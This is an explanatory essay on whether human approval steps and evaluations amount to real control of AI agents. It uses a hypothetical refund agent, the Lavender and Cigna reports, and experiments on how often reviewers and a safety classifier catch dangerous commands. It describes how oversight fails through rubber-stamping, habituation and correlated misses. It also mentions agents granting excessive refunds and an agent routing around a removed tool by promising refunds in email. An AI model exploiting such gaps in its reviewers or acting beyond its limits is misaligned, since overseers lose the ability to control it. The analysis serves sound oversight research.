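# Whether human review and evaluation amount to real control of AI systems

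## AI systems, their reviewers and the meaning of control

Human review and evaluation are two common safeguards for artificial intelligence (AI) systems. In human review, a person examines what a system has produced or is about to do, and can approve, change or reject it. An evaluation systematically assesses a model's performance, capabilities or weaknesses, before or after release. Either safeguard can prevent harm, but it can also leave the system's behaviour unchanged and add only a signature or a test score to the records. Which happens depends largely on how the check connects to the system's actions.

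### A shop and its refund agent

Suppose an online shop uses an AI system to deal with customers. The system can read orders, issue refunds and send emails, and a clerk approves each refund before the shop pays it. *AWS Launches AI Agents That Predict Returns and Process Refunds* (2026), a trade-press report from PYMNTS, describes such products in Amazon's customer-service software.

The system is built around an AI model, a program that has learned from data how to turn an input into an output, in this case text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the model from the AI system, which combines one or more models with other components for practical use. An AI agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps using software tools. The shop steers its agent with a system prompt, a text placed before every conversation, which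 might read "refund only unused goods, within thirty days". The prompt is not connected to the payment system and works only as far as the model follows it.

The model cannot pay anyone by itself. It produces a tool call, a single request for an action outside the model, and other software carries out the action. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, developer documentation from the company that makes the Claude models, describes the cycle. The shop's software sends the model the customer's message and a list of available tools. The model replies with the name of a tool and the details, for example a refund of $40 on order 123. The shop's software runs the operation and returns the result, and the cycle repeats until the model gives a final answer. A check placed between the request and its execution can stop the refund.

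A permission prompt shows a person the action an AI agent proposes and waits for an answer. Anthropic documents one for Claude Code, its programming agent. The prompt displays a short description, the exact command and four options: yes; yes, and don't ask again for commands of that form; yes, and switch to an automatic mode; and no. Two of these options reduce the number of later prompts. In the automatic mode, which Anthropic now makes the usual starting mode for interactive sessions, a second model reviews actions in the person's place.

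The person who answers a programming agent's prompts is also the person who wants the work finished. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, observe that this blurs the line between user and overseer. In the shop, the customer talks to the agent and the clerk reviews it, so the two roles stay separate.

*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) uses the European Union's AI Act's terms for the two organisations involved. The provider develops the system and puts it on the market, and the deployer uses it under its own authority. If the shop bought its agent from a software company, that company is the provider and the shop is the deployer. The division matters for review because the provider decides whether the product can hold a refund for approval, while the deployer decides whether to switch that feature on, who approves refunds and how many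 that person handles in an hour.

### Control and oversight

Policy documents often use "control" and "oversight" interchangeably. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, distinguish them by timing and purpose. Control consists of operational measures, technical or human, used before or during operation to prevent failures. Oversight takes place after the event or through policy and governance. It mostly serves to detect failures, remedy them or give people incentives to prevent future ones. The distinction draws on research about company boards, including a definition of control as "the capacity to initiate, constrain, circumscribe, or terminate action".

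On this account, the $100 limit in the shop's payment software and the clerk's approval before payment are both controls. A manager's monthly review of past refunds is oversight, and so is a procedure that lets a customer appeal to a human after the agent refuses a refund.

Some oversight aims to prevent failures, but Manheim and Homewood argue that it can do so only through some means of control. One of their examples is anomaly detection, in which software flags an unusual pattern and a person steps in. An alert that the agent has refunded the same order six times saves money only if someone can suspend the refund tool. Red-teaming, in which testers attack a system before release to find its weaknesses, likewise prevents nothing until the developer repairs those weaknesses or restricts the system.

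Oversight after the event can still be useful. Banks sometimes detect fraud in time to reverse the transaction, and where errors are easy to undo, correcting them afterwards may be the sensible choice. The shop's agent takes both reversible and irreversible actions. A mistaken refund may be recoverable, but nobody can unsend an email that gives one customer's address to another. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) describes the exchange as "notification rather than control" when an agent takes an irreversible action first and asks afterwards.

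The distinction between control and oversight is less sharp than the definitions suggest, as Manheim and Homewood acknowledge with an example from manufacturing. An inspector stands at the end of an automated production line and rejects faulty goods. Management can describe the inspector as outside oversight of the line, or describe the two together as a single system with a human in the loop. The machinery and the work are the same either way. A shop could likewise call its clerk "control" or "oversight" and defend either label. The label does not affect whether a faulty product can reach a customer without passing the inspector, or whether the inspector can tell faulty goods from sound ones.

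### Gates and switches

Baum and Laux define the reviewer's position by cause and effect. A human is *in the loop* of a decision process if the process cannot produce an effective output without that person's contribution. A human is *on the loop* if the process produces its output whenever nobody outside it intervenes, but the person can prevent, change or override the result. They compare the first position to a gate and the second to a switch.

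The gate definition is deliberately minimal. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a human in the loop as someone who retains decision-making authority by reviewing and approving actions before execution. Baum and Laux require only that the human's action be causally necessary for the outcome. By that standard, a clerk who clicks "approve" on every refund without reading it is still in the loop, because no refund is issued without the click.

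Baum and Laux's definitions also draw a distinction that is missing from older scales of automation. On an influential scale that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published in 2000, the computer at level five carries out its suggestion if the human approves. At level six, it allows the human a limited time to veto the suggestion before it goes ahead. This is one more increment of machine authority on the scale, but Baum and Laux regard it as a difference in kind, because at level six the computer acts even if the human does nothing.

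If the clerk is ill on a day when the agent proposes 200 refunds, a shop that requires the clerk's approval pays none of them. Customers complain, and the manager soon learns that something is wrong. With a thirty-minute veto window, the shop pays all 200, including the fraudulent ones, and the day looks normal. Extending the window to a whole day would give a working clerk more opportunities to object, but the refunds would still be paid if the clerk were absent. Similarly, when the clerk is overworked, required approval creates a costly, visible backlog, whereas a veto window lets refunds be paid without review.

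OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, a guide for developers, shows how to make an AI agent wait for human approval before it takes certain actions. In one example, the developer marks a support agent's tool for cancelling orders as needing approval. When the model calls the tool, the software records an interruption instead of running it, saves the state of the task and resumes only after someone has approved or rejected the request. This check covers only the actions that trigger it. In a related OpenAI example, an email tool requires review when the subject line contains the word "refund", so an email with the subject "Your money back" would go out without review.

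Baum and Laux ask whether a person can intervene before the system's output takes effect, however much time has passed. If the shop holds its refunds all week and the clerk reviews them on Friday before release, the clerk can still stop any of them. But if it pays immediately and the clerk reads the log five minutes later, the clerk can influence only future refunds. Baum and Laux also recognise a form of corrective influence in which people set limits before the system operates.

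One person can hold several of these positions at once. Baum and Laux describe a car that needs the driver's confirmation to change lanes, chooses its own route unless the driver overrides it, and brakes in an emergency too fast for anyone to intervene. The shop's clerk may similarly be in the loop for refunds and on the loop for emails. These mixtures are often intentional. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists both approval checkpoints and on-the-loop monitoring as forms of human oversight, on the grounds that people cannot approve every action when agents carry out long chains of them. A company's statement that it keeps "a human in the loop" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which actions the human must approve.

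### Binding and discriminating checks

Requiring a clerk to approve every refund ensures that none is issued without the clerk, but the clerk may not be able to tell a good refund from a bad one. Any check on an AI system therefore raises the questions of whether the system can bypass it and whether the people doing the checking can tell good results from bad ones.

The first is whether the check is *binding*, meaning that an action must pass it before taking effect. The clerk's required approval is binding, and so is a payment limit in software, even though no human takes part. A veto window is not binding, because the refund proceeds if nobody looks at it.

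The second is whether the check is *discriminating*, meaning that its verdict differs reliably between harmful and harmless actions. Refusals alone are weak evidence of this. If 50 of 1,000 refund requests are fraudulent and a clerk rejects one in five at random, the clerk stops, on average, 10 fraudulent refunds and 190 honest ones. Of the 800 approved, 40 are fraudulent, the same 5% as before the review.

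In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) reach a similar pair of requirements for human overseers, who must be able to recognise when action is necessary and have the causal influence to carry it out. They warn that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control when it makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do so. Both requirements describe a person's capacities, but it seems more useful here to describe the check itself, partly because software can also act as a reviewer, and partly because a competent clerk with full authority may still approve everything on a busy afternoon. Time, information and authority allow a reviewer to distinguish what should be approved from what should not, but they don't guarantee that the reviewer will do so.

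Four versions of the shop show how the answers combine. The figures are illustrative and assume the same 1,000 requests and a good reviewer who spots 45 of the 50 fraudulent refunds and wrongly objects to 10 of the 950 honest ones.

| Arrangement | Binding? | Discriminating? | Fraudulent refunds the agent pays | Honest refunds the agent does not pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A clerk must approve, and approves everything | Yes | No | 50 | 0 |
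| An accurate warning appears, but nobody must heed it and nobody does | No | Yes | 50 | 0 |
| A careful clerk must approve | Yes | Yes | 5 | 10 |
| The agent has no refund tool | No verdict needed | No verdict needed | 0 | 950 |

The clerk who approves everything is a rubber stamp, because the required approval would be given to anything the agent submitted. The sample code in OpenAI's guide does the same on a small scale. It goes through the pending requests, prints a notice that each one requires approval, and approves it. The code only demonstrates the mechanism, and a developer would normally replace the automatic approval with a real decision. A shop that copied the code unchanged would still have the same 50 losses, despite a working approval step and a complete log of approvals.

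The ignored warning leads to the same losses as the rubber stamp, but the reason and the remedy are different. The shop already has the information it needs. If its software held every flagged refund until someone had dealt with it, the warning could stop up to 45 of the 50 fraudulent payments. With the rubber stamp, enforcing the approval step more strictly would not help, because the clerk approves refunds without judging each one.

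It can be hard to tell from the outside whether a reviewer is careful. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a real shop in the company's offices run by an AI agent called Claudius. Anthropic added a second agent, Seymour Cash, as a manager to curb Claudius's generosity. Cash refused more than a hundred requests for lenient treatment of customers, but granted about eight times as many. An approval rate of roughly eight in nine does not by itself show that Cash reviewed carelessly, since many of the requests may have deserved approval. Anthropic's own assessment gives better grounds for doubt. Both agents ran on the same underlying model and shared many blind spots, and the company thought the shop might have become profitable in spite of its manager.

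The agent with no refund tool is a different case because there is no refund request to judge. In Anthropic's Claude Code, a rule that denies an entire tool removes it from the information the model receives, so the model has nothing to call. In the office shop, Anthropic withheld access to a payment interface so that Claudius would always check with a human before making purchases. The drawback of such a restriction, shown in the last column of the table, is that staff must now handle all 950 honest refunds themselves.

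A missing tool prevents only the actions that depend on it. Without a refund tool, the shop's agent could still email a customer and promise a refund, which the shop might then feel obliged to honour. Something similar happened when Anthropic added a manager, Seymour Cash, instead of removing a tool. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and each refund or credit gave up all the revenue from a sale.

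## What makes a human approval more than a signature

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, take the main purpose of human oversight to be reducing risk. They argue that a reviewer serves this purpose, and is more than a rubber stamp, when they have causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. Taking these away from the refund clerk one at a time shows what each contributes.

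### Four conditions for an effective reviewer

*Causal power* is the ability to change what the system does or what follows from it. The clerk has it if pressing "reject" stops the payment. If the software instead pays as soon as the agent proposes a refund and only logs the clerk's answer, every fraudulent refund goes out, however carefully the clerk reads. Sterz and colleagues call such a choice a pseudo-option, and give the examples of a broken stop button and a workplace that ignores the reviewer's actions by default. A working stop button does give the reviewer causal power, even if stopping a whole production line is unattractive. Causal power is a weaker requirement than a binding check, since a clerk with a thirty-minute veto window has it too.

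*Epistemic access* is sufficient knowledge of the situation, including which risks are present and which action would reduce them. A clerk whose screen shows only the order number, the amount and the agent's recommendation can stop any refund but has no basis for deciding which ones to stop. The clerk doesn't need to know how a language model works, but does need the warehouse's record of what was returned. Sterz and colleagues add that understanding a system's inputs can matter as much as understanding its outputs. For example, if the agent relied on a customer's photograph of a broken vase, the clerk needs to see the photograph.

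*Self-control* is the ability to decide on any of the available actions and then carry it out. Alcohol or lack of sleep can take it away, and so can uneventful work. Sterz and colleagues imagine someone overseeing a fleet of driverless vehicles, where so little happens that a normal person's mind wanders. The shop's clerk may start the day checking every return record and, by the 180th refund, look at the records without taking them in. A reliable agent makes this worse. After a long run without bad consequences, people can slip into what the psychologists Parasuraman and Manzey called "learned carelessness". *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to detect AI systems outside human control, likewise reports that operators review outputs less critically as agents prove useful.

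*Fitting intentions* means that the reviewer wants to reduce the risk while giving proper weight to the other interests involved. The extreme case in Sterz and colleagues' paper is a racist who oversees a university admissions system and overrides it whenever it ranks people of colour highly. Conflicting duties are probably a more common problem. A shop that pays its clerk by the number of refunds cleared per hour gives the clerk a reason not to look for fraud. If every rejection requires a written report, a clerk who expects to struggle with the explanation may also approve a refund that looks wrong.

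All these shops log the same "approved by clerk", but they need different repairs. One has to reconnect a button, another has to put the return record on the screen, and the others have to shorten shifts or change how they pay people. Training would help the tired clerk a little but do nothing for the clerk with the disconnected button.

### Whether the conditions are enough

Sterz and colleagues say that a reviewer is effective "if and only if" all four conditions hold. They argue that a person can usually reduce a risk reliably *only if* some available action would avert it and the person is able to take that action, knows about the risk and wants to avert it. This is a good reason to think each condition is necessary, but it doesn't show that the four together are sufficient. They make sufficiency part of the definition instead of arguing for it.

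A clerk with a working button, full records, a clear head and honest motives can still be fooled by a well-forged receipt. If this means the clerk's knowledge was not "sufficient", nobody can tell whether that condition holds until the outcome is known, and a shop cannot use it to decide in advance whether its reviewer is any good. If the clerk's knowledge was sufficient, meeting the conditions does not guarantee a correct verdict. It seems best to read the conditions as describing a person who is well placed to review, and to use measured catch rates to determine how often such a person succeeds.

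The paper also treats effectiveness as a matter of degree. An "effective" reviewer is one who is effective enough for a particular context, and the paper leaves open how much is enough. A clerk with two minutes per refund may be effective enough for $40 headphones but not for a $4,000 camera. This is sensible as long as nobody treats the conditions for effectiveness as interchangeable. Doubling the information on the screen does not make up for a button that doesn't work, so a shop that averaged its reviewers' scores across the conditions would get a misleading result.

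On this account, causal power, epistemic access and self-control also make a person morally responsible for an outcome, though the paper warns against applying the definition directly in law. So a shop cannot make its clerk morally responsible for a fraud merely by collecting a signature. If the shop hid the return record, the clerk lacked epistemic access, which both responsibility and effective review require.

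### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, give a different account, which starts from the whole system rather than the reviewer. They developed it for the debate about weapons that select and attack targets by themselves. Many governments and campaigners in that debate had agreed that humans must keep "meaningful human control", but they had no detailed theory of what the phrase meant. The two philosophers argue that a human's mere presence in the loop is not enough for such control, and they propose two necessary conditions, which they call tracking and tracing.

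*Tracking* requires a system, including the people who operate it, to respond to the relevant human moral reasons and to the facts that bear on them. The idea comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, and it depends on what the system would do if circumstances were different. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate it with an image classifier that told wolves from huskies almost perfectly by responding to snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf photographs it had learned from. The classifier would have labelled a husky in snow a wolf. A refund agent that approved requests from polite customers could have an equally good record if fraudsters happened to be rude. One can test for tracking by changing only the fact that matters and seeing whether the verdict changes.

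*Tracing* requires at least one person, somewhere in the system's design or use, who is in a position to understand both what the system can do and that others may rightly hold them to account for it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that its military users will answer for it, and commanders who accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. None of them satisfies the condition, because each has only one of the two kinds of understanding. The shop has the same problem if the software company knows that its agent cannot spot an edited photograph, while the manager, who takes responsibility for refunds, believes that it can.

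Tracking can also succeed at one level and fail at another. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) takes an example from the philosopher Giulio Mecacci. A self-driving car may respond to every immediate reason to slow down, merge or yield, and still ignore the driver's broader plan to get home safely rather than quickly. Similarly, if the shop introduced refunds to keep loyal customers, a clerk could apply the thirty-day rule correctly to every refund and still drive those customers away.

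The two accounts disagree about a commander who knows that an autonomous weapon cannot comply with the laws of war but uses it anyway to gain a military advantage. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that this attack satisfies both of their conditions, because the weapon responds to the commander's reasons, even though they are bad, and the attack can be traced to someone who understood it. They accept this result because they regard meaningful control as necessary, but not sufficient, for a system to be morally good. Under Sterz and colleagues' standard, the commander fails the requirement of fitting intentions. The accounts disagree in the same way about a shop owner who sets the refund agent to refuse valid claims, since the owner fully controls the agent but does nothing to safeguard customers.

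Whether the case really divides them depends on what counts as a reason. Baum, Kiener and colleagues discuss the philosopher Herman Veluwenkamp's argument that tracking should concern *normative* reasons, the considerations that actually count for or against an action, regardless of what motivates the person in charge. The owner's greed is not a normative reason, so on his reading the refund agent fails the tracking condition too. But Veluwenkamp himself points out that if such reasons apply equally to everybody, a system's responding to them no longer shows *whose* control it is under. Baum and colleagues answer by tying reasons to roles. For example, a supervisor has reasons to make time for students that a stranger does not have, so a system that responds to those reasons is responding to the supervisor's reasons. They concede that this limits the account to cases in which someone occupies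 such a role.

### Judgements formed through the machine

A reviewer may meet most of these demands and still repeat the system's mistakes. Baum and Laux observe that two people in identical positions can differ in whether they form their judgement independently of the system or through it. A radiologist who examines a mammogram, considers the patient's history and also looks at the areas the software has flagged forms a separate judgement, an arrangement Baum and Laux call complementary. A surgeon who operates with an augmented-reality display, which overlays tissue boundaries and risk zones on the field of view, perceives the patient partly through the software, an arrangement they call hybrid. Their test is whether the person could, in principle, have reached the same judgement independently.

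Thinking through a machine can be very useful, since the display shows the surgeon things that would otherwise be invisible. But it is a poor way to check the machine, because if the software draws a boundary in the wrong place, the surgeon sees it there too.

In the shop, a careful clerk caught 45 of 50 fraudulent refunds. Suppose this clerk now works from the agent's summaries instead of the warehouse records. The agent proposed those 50 refunds because it wrongly concluded that the goods had been returned, so it describes them as returned in its summaries. The clerk reads all 50 summaries carefully, wants to prevent fraud and has the power to stop each payment, but approves every one. A second opinion adds protection to the extent that its errors differ from those of the first, and here the clerk repeats the agent's errors by relying on its summaries.

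The dependence can build up slowly. Baum and Laux describe a clinician who oversees software that warns when intensive care patients are deteriorating. After long use, the clinician has come to perceive risk the way the software does, even when overriding an alert. They call this position precarious because effective oversight requires an assessment at least partly independent of the system being overseen.

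Their test may be too generous in one respect. Baum and Laux count a judge who consults a computer-generated score for the risk of reoffending as a complementary case, since the judge can weigh the law and the facts separately. But Sterz and colleagues point out that such a score can act as an anchor. Someone who has seen a high score becomes more aware of the information that fits it and more likely to conclude that the risk is high. So a judge who could have formed an independent view may not have done so, and a check depends on how the reviewer actually reached the verdict.

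Changing the order in which information appears can help with this. Sterz and colleagues suggest showing the machine's output only after the reviewer has decided, or making reviewers think about the case for a while before deciding. Forcing people to reflect seems to partly counter anchoring, though they like the system less. The shop could show its clerk the return record first and reveal the agent's recommendation after the clerk has answered. Refunds would take longer, which is presumably why few shops would consider it.

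### Bombing targets reportedly approved in twenty seconds

+972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation published with the news site Local Call, describes how the Israeli military reportedly selected people to bomb in the first weeks of the Gaza war that began in October 2023. According to the six Israeli intelligence officers it relies on, a system called Lavender scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 for the likelihood of being a militant, and at its peak marked some 37,000 people as potential targets. One officer recalled spending about 20 seconds on each alleged junior militant, to check that the target was male, and having "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". After this check, the expected civilian harm still had to be examined separately.

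The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) reject this account. In a statement published by The Guardian as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), they deny using an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. They describe Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and say their directives require analysts to examine each target independently. But Human Rights Watch (2024) describes Lavender as a tool that rates people's suspected affiliation with armed groups. Fortune (2024) noted that it could not verify the unnamed officers' claims. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from a British defence think tank, says outsiders cannot fully judge the reports without access to the IDF's systems.

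If the officers' account is right, the approval failed most clearly on epistemic access. Checking the target's sex was binding and could catch a woman marked by mistake, but it could not distinguish a militant from another man, such as one who shared a militant's name or had acquired a militant's old phone. The officers' account also bears on causal power and intentions. They said that they had to treat Lavender's output essentially as an order, and one recalled superiors shouting for more targets.

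The military reportedly had evidence for trusting the system, because intelligence staff had checked a random sample of several hundred marked people by hand and found the marking correct in 90% of cases. Such a sample estimates how many names on a list are wrong, but it doesn't help an analyst decide whether a particular name is one of them. The result also doesn't apply to a different list. One officer said that on days when there weren't enough targets, the military attacked people with lower scores, among whom the error rate may well have been higher.

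Tracing leads to a less obvious verdict, because commanders who knew the error rate and accepted it for speed would have understood the system's limits, and the process would have responded to their reasons. On Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's original account, the commanders might therefore have had meaningful human control, but not the analysts who gave the approvals. On Veluwenkamp's reading, the process would fail because it did not respond to whether a marked man was a civilian.

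Parts of both accounts can be true. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), a legal commentary, finds them "at least partially consonant" and asks what happened after the machine's initial screening. A directive can require an independent examination that analysts under pressure don't carry out. The accounts are harder to reconcile on whether Lavender rated people at all.

### Insurance claims reportedly rejected in batches

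The same problem arises in a dispute about the American health insurer Cigna, except that the harm there would be a wrongful refusal. In March 2023 the news organisation ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported on Cigna software that compared the diagnosis on each claim with the tests and procedures the company accepted for it. When the two did not match, company doctors reportedly signed off the rejections in batches without opening the patients' files. ProPublica reported more than 300,000 rejections in two months of 2022, at an average of 1.2 seconds each.

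Cigna called the report biased and incomplete. It said that the software does simple matching and is not AI, that it speeds up payment for routine services, and that the review doesn't deny anyone care because it happens after treatment. The last point is about the size of the harm, since a patient may still receive the bill, and doesn't explain what the doctor's signature added to the software's result.

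### When a fast approval is a competent one

A quick approval can still be a real decision. Sterz and colleagues describe a person overseeing a factory robot who sees that it is about to injure a worker and immediately hits the stop button. They count this as a real decision and the person as an effective overseer. The overseer can see everything they need to know, and only one action makes sense. An experienced clerk comparing an order number with a warehouse scan may also need only a few seconds.

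It is useful to compare the time a reviewer took with the time the necessary steps require. Twenty seconds is enough to hear whether a voice is male, but not to follow the procedure that +972 Magazine's sources remembered from earlier wars, in which an officer cross-checked the evidence that someone was a senior Hamas member, found out where the person lived and established when they were at home. One source defended the shorter check by saying that junior militants did not justify the staff time. That is an argument for skipping the longer examination, and it implies that the 20-second check did not replace it.

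In Cigna's case, the comparison depends on what the doctor was supposed to do. A doctor might take about a second to confirm that a diagnosis and a procedure do not match on a list, but that only repeats the software's check. To judge whether a particular patient needed the procedure, the doctor has to open the file. At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 claims take 100 hours. If a proper reading takes five minutes, which is only an assumption, 100 hours would cover 1,200 claims, or 0.4% of them.

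An officer may need very little time to give final approval if an analyst has already done a slow, independent examination. It then matters whether the analyst actually did this, and the IDF's defence depends on it.

A slow approval is also weak evidence of careful review, since a request can sit open on a screen while the clerk does something else. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) uses the phrase "fictional human oversight" for arrangements in which the reviewer cannot in practice exercise independent judgement. Because a high approval rate may reflect either a good model or a review that is only a formality, the paper proposes measuring the average review time alongside other signs, such as how often reviewers detect planted errors. An average of 20 seconds over 1,000 refunds could mean that the clerk glanced at each request for 20 seconds, or that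 the clerk spent five seconds on each of 950 routine refunds and about five minutes on each of the 50 that looked suspicious.

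## How often people catch the errors of AI systems they review

The catch rate, the share of harmful actions or wrong outputs that a check stops, is more direct evidence of how well review works than a reviewer's speed or approval rate. Calculating it requires knowing which outputs were wrong, so most of the evidence comes from experiments in which researchers planted the errors or already had the right answers. Measured catch rates range from about one error in twenty to about three in four.

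### Why reviewers miss errors

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), an essay about industrial plants and aircraft, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed that designers automate a task because they consider the human operator unreliable, then ask the same operator to watch the machine and take over when it fails. She cited research showing that even motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. Operators also lose the skill they would need to take over, because the machine now does the work that kept them in practice. *Innovating with Generative AI* (2026) raises the same concern about product development, where junior staff who let AI do the work that would have trained them may never learn to recognise when its output is wrong.

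Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking for oneself. Researchers first described it in aviation. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on hiring software, quotes a definition by Mosier and colleagues that separates two kinds of error. In an omission error, the system fails to flag a problem and the person misses it too, as when the shop's clerk overlooks an edited photograph that the agent did not flag. In a commission error, the person follows a wrong recommendation, as when the clerk approves a refund because the agent wrongly recommended it.

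Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the experiments in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010) and traced both complacency and automation bias largely to attention. People monitor a machine less well when other tasks compete for their time. They found this effect in experts as well as beginners, and concluded that training and instructions do not prevent automation bias.

People also have less incentive to look for errors when errors are rare. Knowledge at Wharton's *When better AI makes oversight harder* describes research by the business professors Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon on the cost of motivating people to oversee reliable systems. As an illustration, suppose a careful check always reveals a fraud but takes effort the clerk values at $2, and the shop can pay a reward only for frauds the clerk catches. If 5% of refunds are fraudulent, the reward must be at least $40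 per catch to make checking worthwhile. If a better agent reduces fraud to 0.5%, the reward must be at least $400. In the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*, Cachon says that workers realise a careful review will probably find nothing, so they put in less effort. An experiment with recruiters by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, summarised by the HBS AI Institute at Harvard Business School, also suggests that a person and machine working together may not improve in step with the machine's accuracy.

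People who have approved the same kind of prompt many times may start answering it without reading it, an effect called habituation. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its programming agent approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it presents. About 62% of users have either used a mode that skips permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands (typed instructions to the computer), so some no longer see many of the prompts. Anthropic acknowledges that most of the approved commands were probably safe.

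People anchor on answers they have already seen, both in simple decisions and when judges read risk scores. Harvard's engineering school describes experiments by Buçinca and colleagues in which people accepted wrong suggestions from AI even when they could have decided correctly on their own.

Seeing an AI's answer may also stop people from admitting that they don't know. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 people were given difficult questions and could always decline to answer. The questions were designed so that the AI's advice was wrong. *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* (Constantin, 2026) reports that when advice was available, the share of "I don't know" responses fell from 44% to 3% and the share of correct answers from 27% to 9%.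 People declined less often whether they asked for the advice or were simply shown it. Because the advice was always wrong, the experiments cannot show whether AI makes people less accurate overall. They do suggest that a clerk who would have passed a doubtful refund to a manager may approve it if the agent recommends it.

### A dangerous command in front of 1,053 testers

In August 2026, Anthropic published a trial of how well people review permission prompts. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. Only the text changed, so approving the prompt ran nothing dangerous.

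The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%, with a margin of sampling error of about two percentage points either way. The share they stopped fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

This decline is consistent with habituation, but the trial does not fully isolate that effect. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people. Those who had already answered 50 prompts may have been quicker or less careful from the start. A stronger test would randomly assign when the dangerous command appears, or show each person several dangerous commands.

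Anthropic also tested the classifier that reviews actions in Claude Code's automatic mode on the same commands. The classifier blocked 937 of them (89%), and its block rate did not change with session length. The published counts are enough to calculate how much the two reviewers overlapped.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
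| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If either the testers or the classifier could stop a command, together they would stop 943, or 89.6%. Of those, the testers alone would miss 800 and the classifier alone would miss six.

The testers caught six (5%) of the 116 commands that the classifier missed. They refused 13.6% of all the commands, so they would have caught about 16 of the 116 if their misses were unrelated to the classifier's. The most likely explanation is that some commands looked harmless to both. A human who reviews whatever a classifier lets through therefore sees unusually hard cases, and the human's average catch rate overstates what the extra review will add.

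The total of 943 also depends on the testers behaving the same way if a classifier screened commands before they did. They might pay less attention, since they would see dangerous commands even more rarely and could assume that the classifier had already checked the commands. But they might do better if the classifier spared them most routine prompts. The trial did not test the classifier and the testers together.

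A good check must stop harmful commands and let harmless ones through, but the comparison measures only the first. A classifier that blocked every command would have scored 100%, and Anthropic's announcement doesn't include how many harmless commands the testers or the classifier stopped during the trial. The classifier does let most work proceed in ordinary use, since Gusto, one company that adopted it, saw a refusal in only about 10% of sessions.

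### How far the trial's result carries over

The testers had nothing of their own at risk. Developers working on their own projects might read a command that deletes files more carefully, and they would know better which files matter. Other features of the trial could have made the testers look better than ordinary users. People who know they are being evaluated tend to take more care, and one dangerous command per session is probably far more than most developers encounter. The rate for developers at work could be higher or lower than 13.6%.

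Anthropic was also studying its own product. It published the trial while announcing that the automatic mode would become the default on most of its plans, and it promotes that mode partly because the agent can work longer without interruption. The classifier might have done less well on a different set of dangerous commands, but if the testers' catch rate stayed the same, the classifier's would have to fall by more than five-sixths to match it.

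The programmer Simon Willison, who has no stake in the classifier's success, finds the basic comparison believable. In his blog post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), he agrees that asking people to click "OK" every few steps will not produce safe behaviour. He also points out that the classifier would have let 11% of the dangerous commands through.

### Doctors who saw the AI's diagnosis

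Unlike the testers, doctors reading medical images can usually examine the evidence themselves. In a laboratory experiment published in 2023, 40 clinicians from 20 hospitals looked for ruptured ligaments in 200 MRI scans of knees. Each clinician read all the scans twice, once with an AI system's diagnosis and once without, at least two weeks apart. The AI raised their average accuracy from 87.2% to 96.4%.

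The clinicians still made 290 errors in 8,000 readings with the AI's help. In 132 of them (45.5%), the clinician had been right without the AI but switched to the wrong answer when the AI was wrong. The researchers attributed these errors to automation bias. The 45.5% is a share of the 290 errors, not the rate at which clinicians followed the AI's mistakes.

The published breakdown of the readings lets us calculate how well the clinicians did when the AI was right and when it was wrong.

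| | Clinicians correct without AI | Clinicians correct with AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI diagnosis right | 88% | 99% |
| AI diagnosis wrong | 77% | 67% |
| All readings | 87% | 96% |

The overall result improved so much because the AI was right in about 91% of readings. But the share of the AI's errors that clinicians caught fell from 77% to 67%.

Even the figure of 132 probably overstates the AI's influence a little. In about 60 readings where the AI was wrong, clinicians moved in the opposite direction, from a wrong answer without help to a right one after seeing the AI's advice. People sometimes change their minds when they reread a difficult scan, so some of the 132 changes may have happened regardless of what the AI suggested.

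None of the clinicians interviewed afterwards thought the AI had misled them, so asking reviewers whether they rely too much on a system is a poor way to find out.

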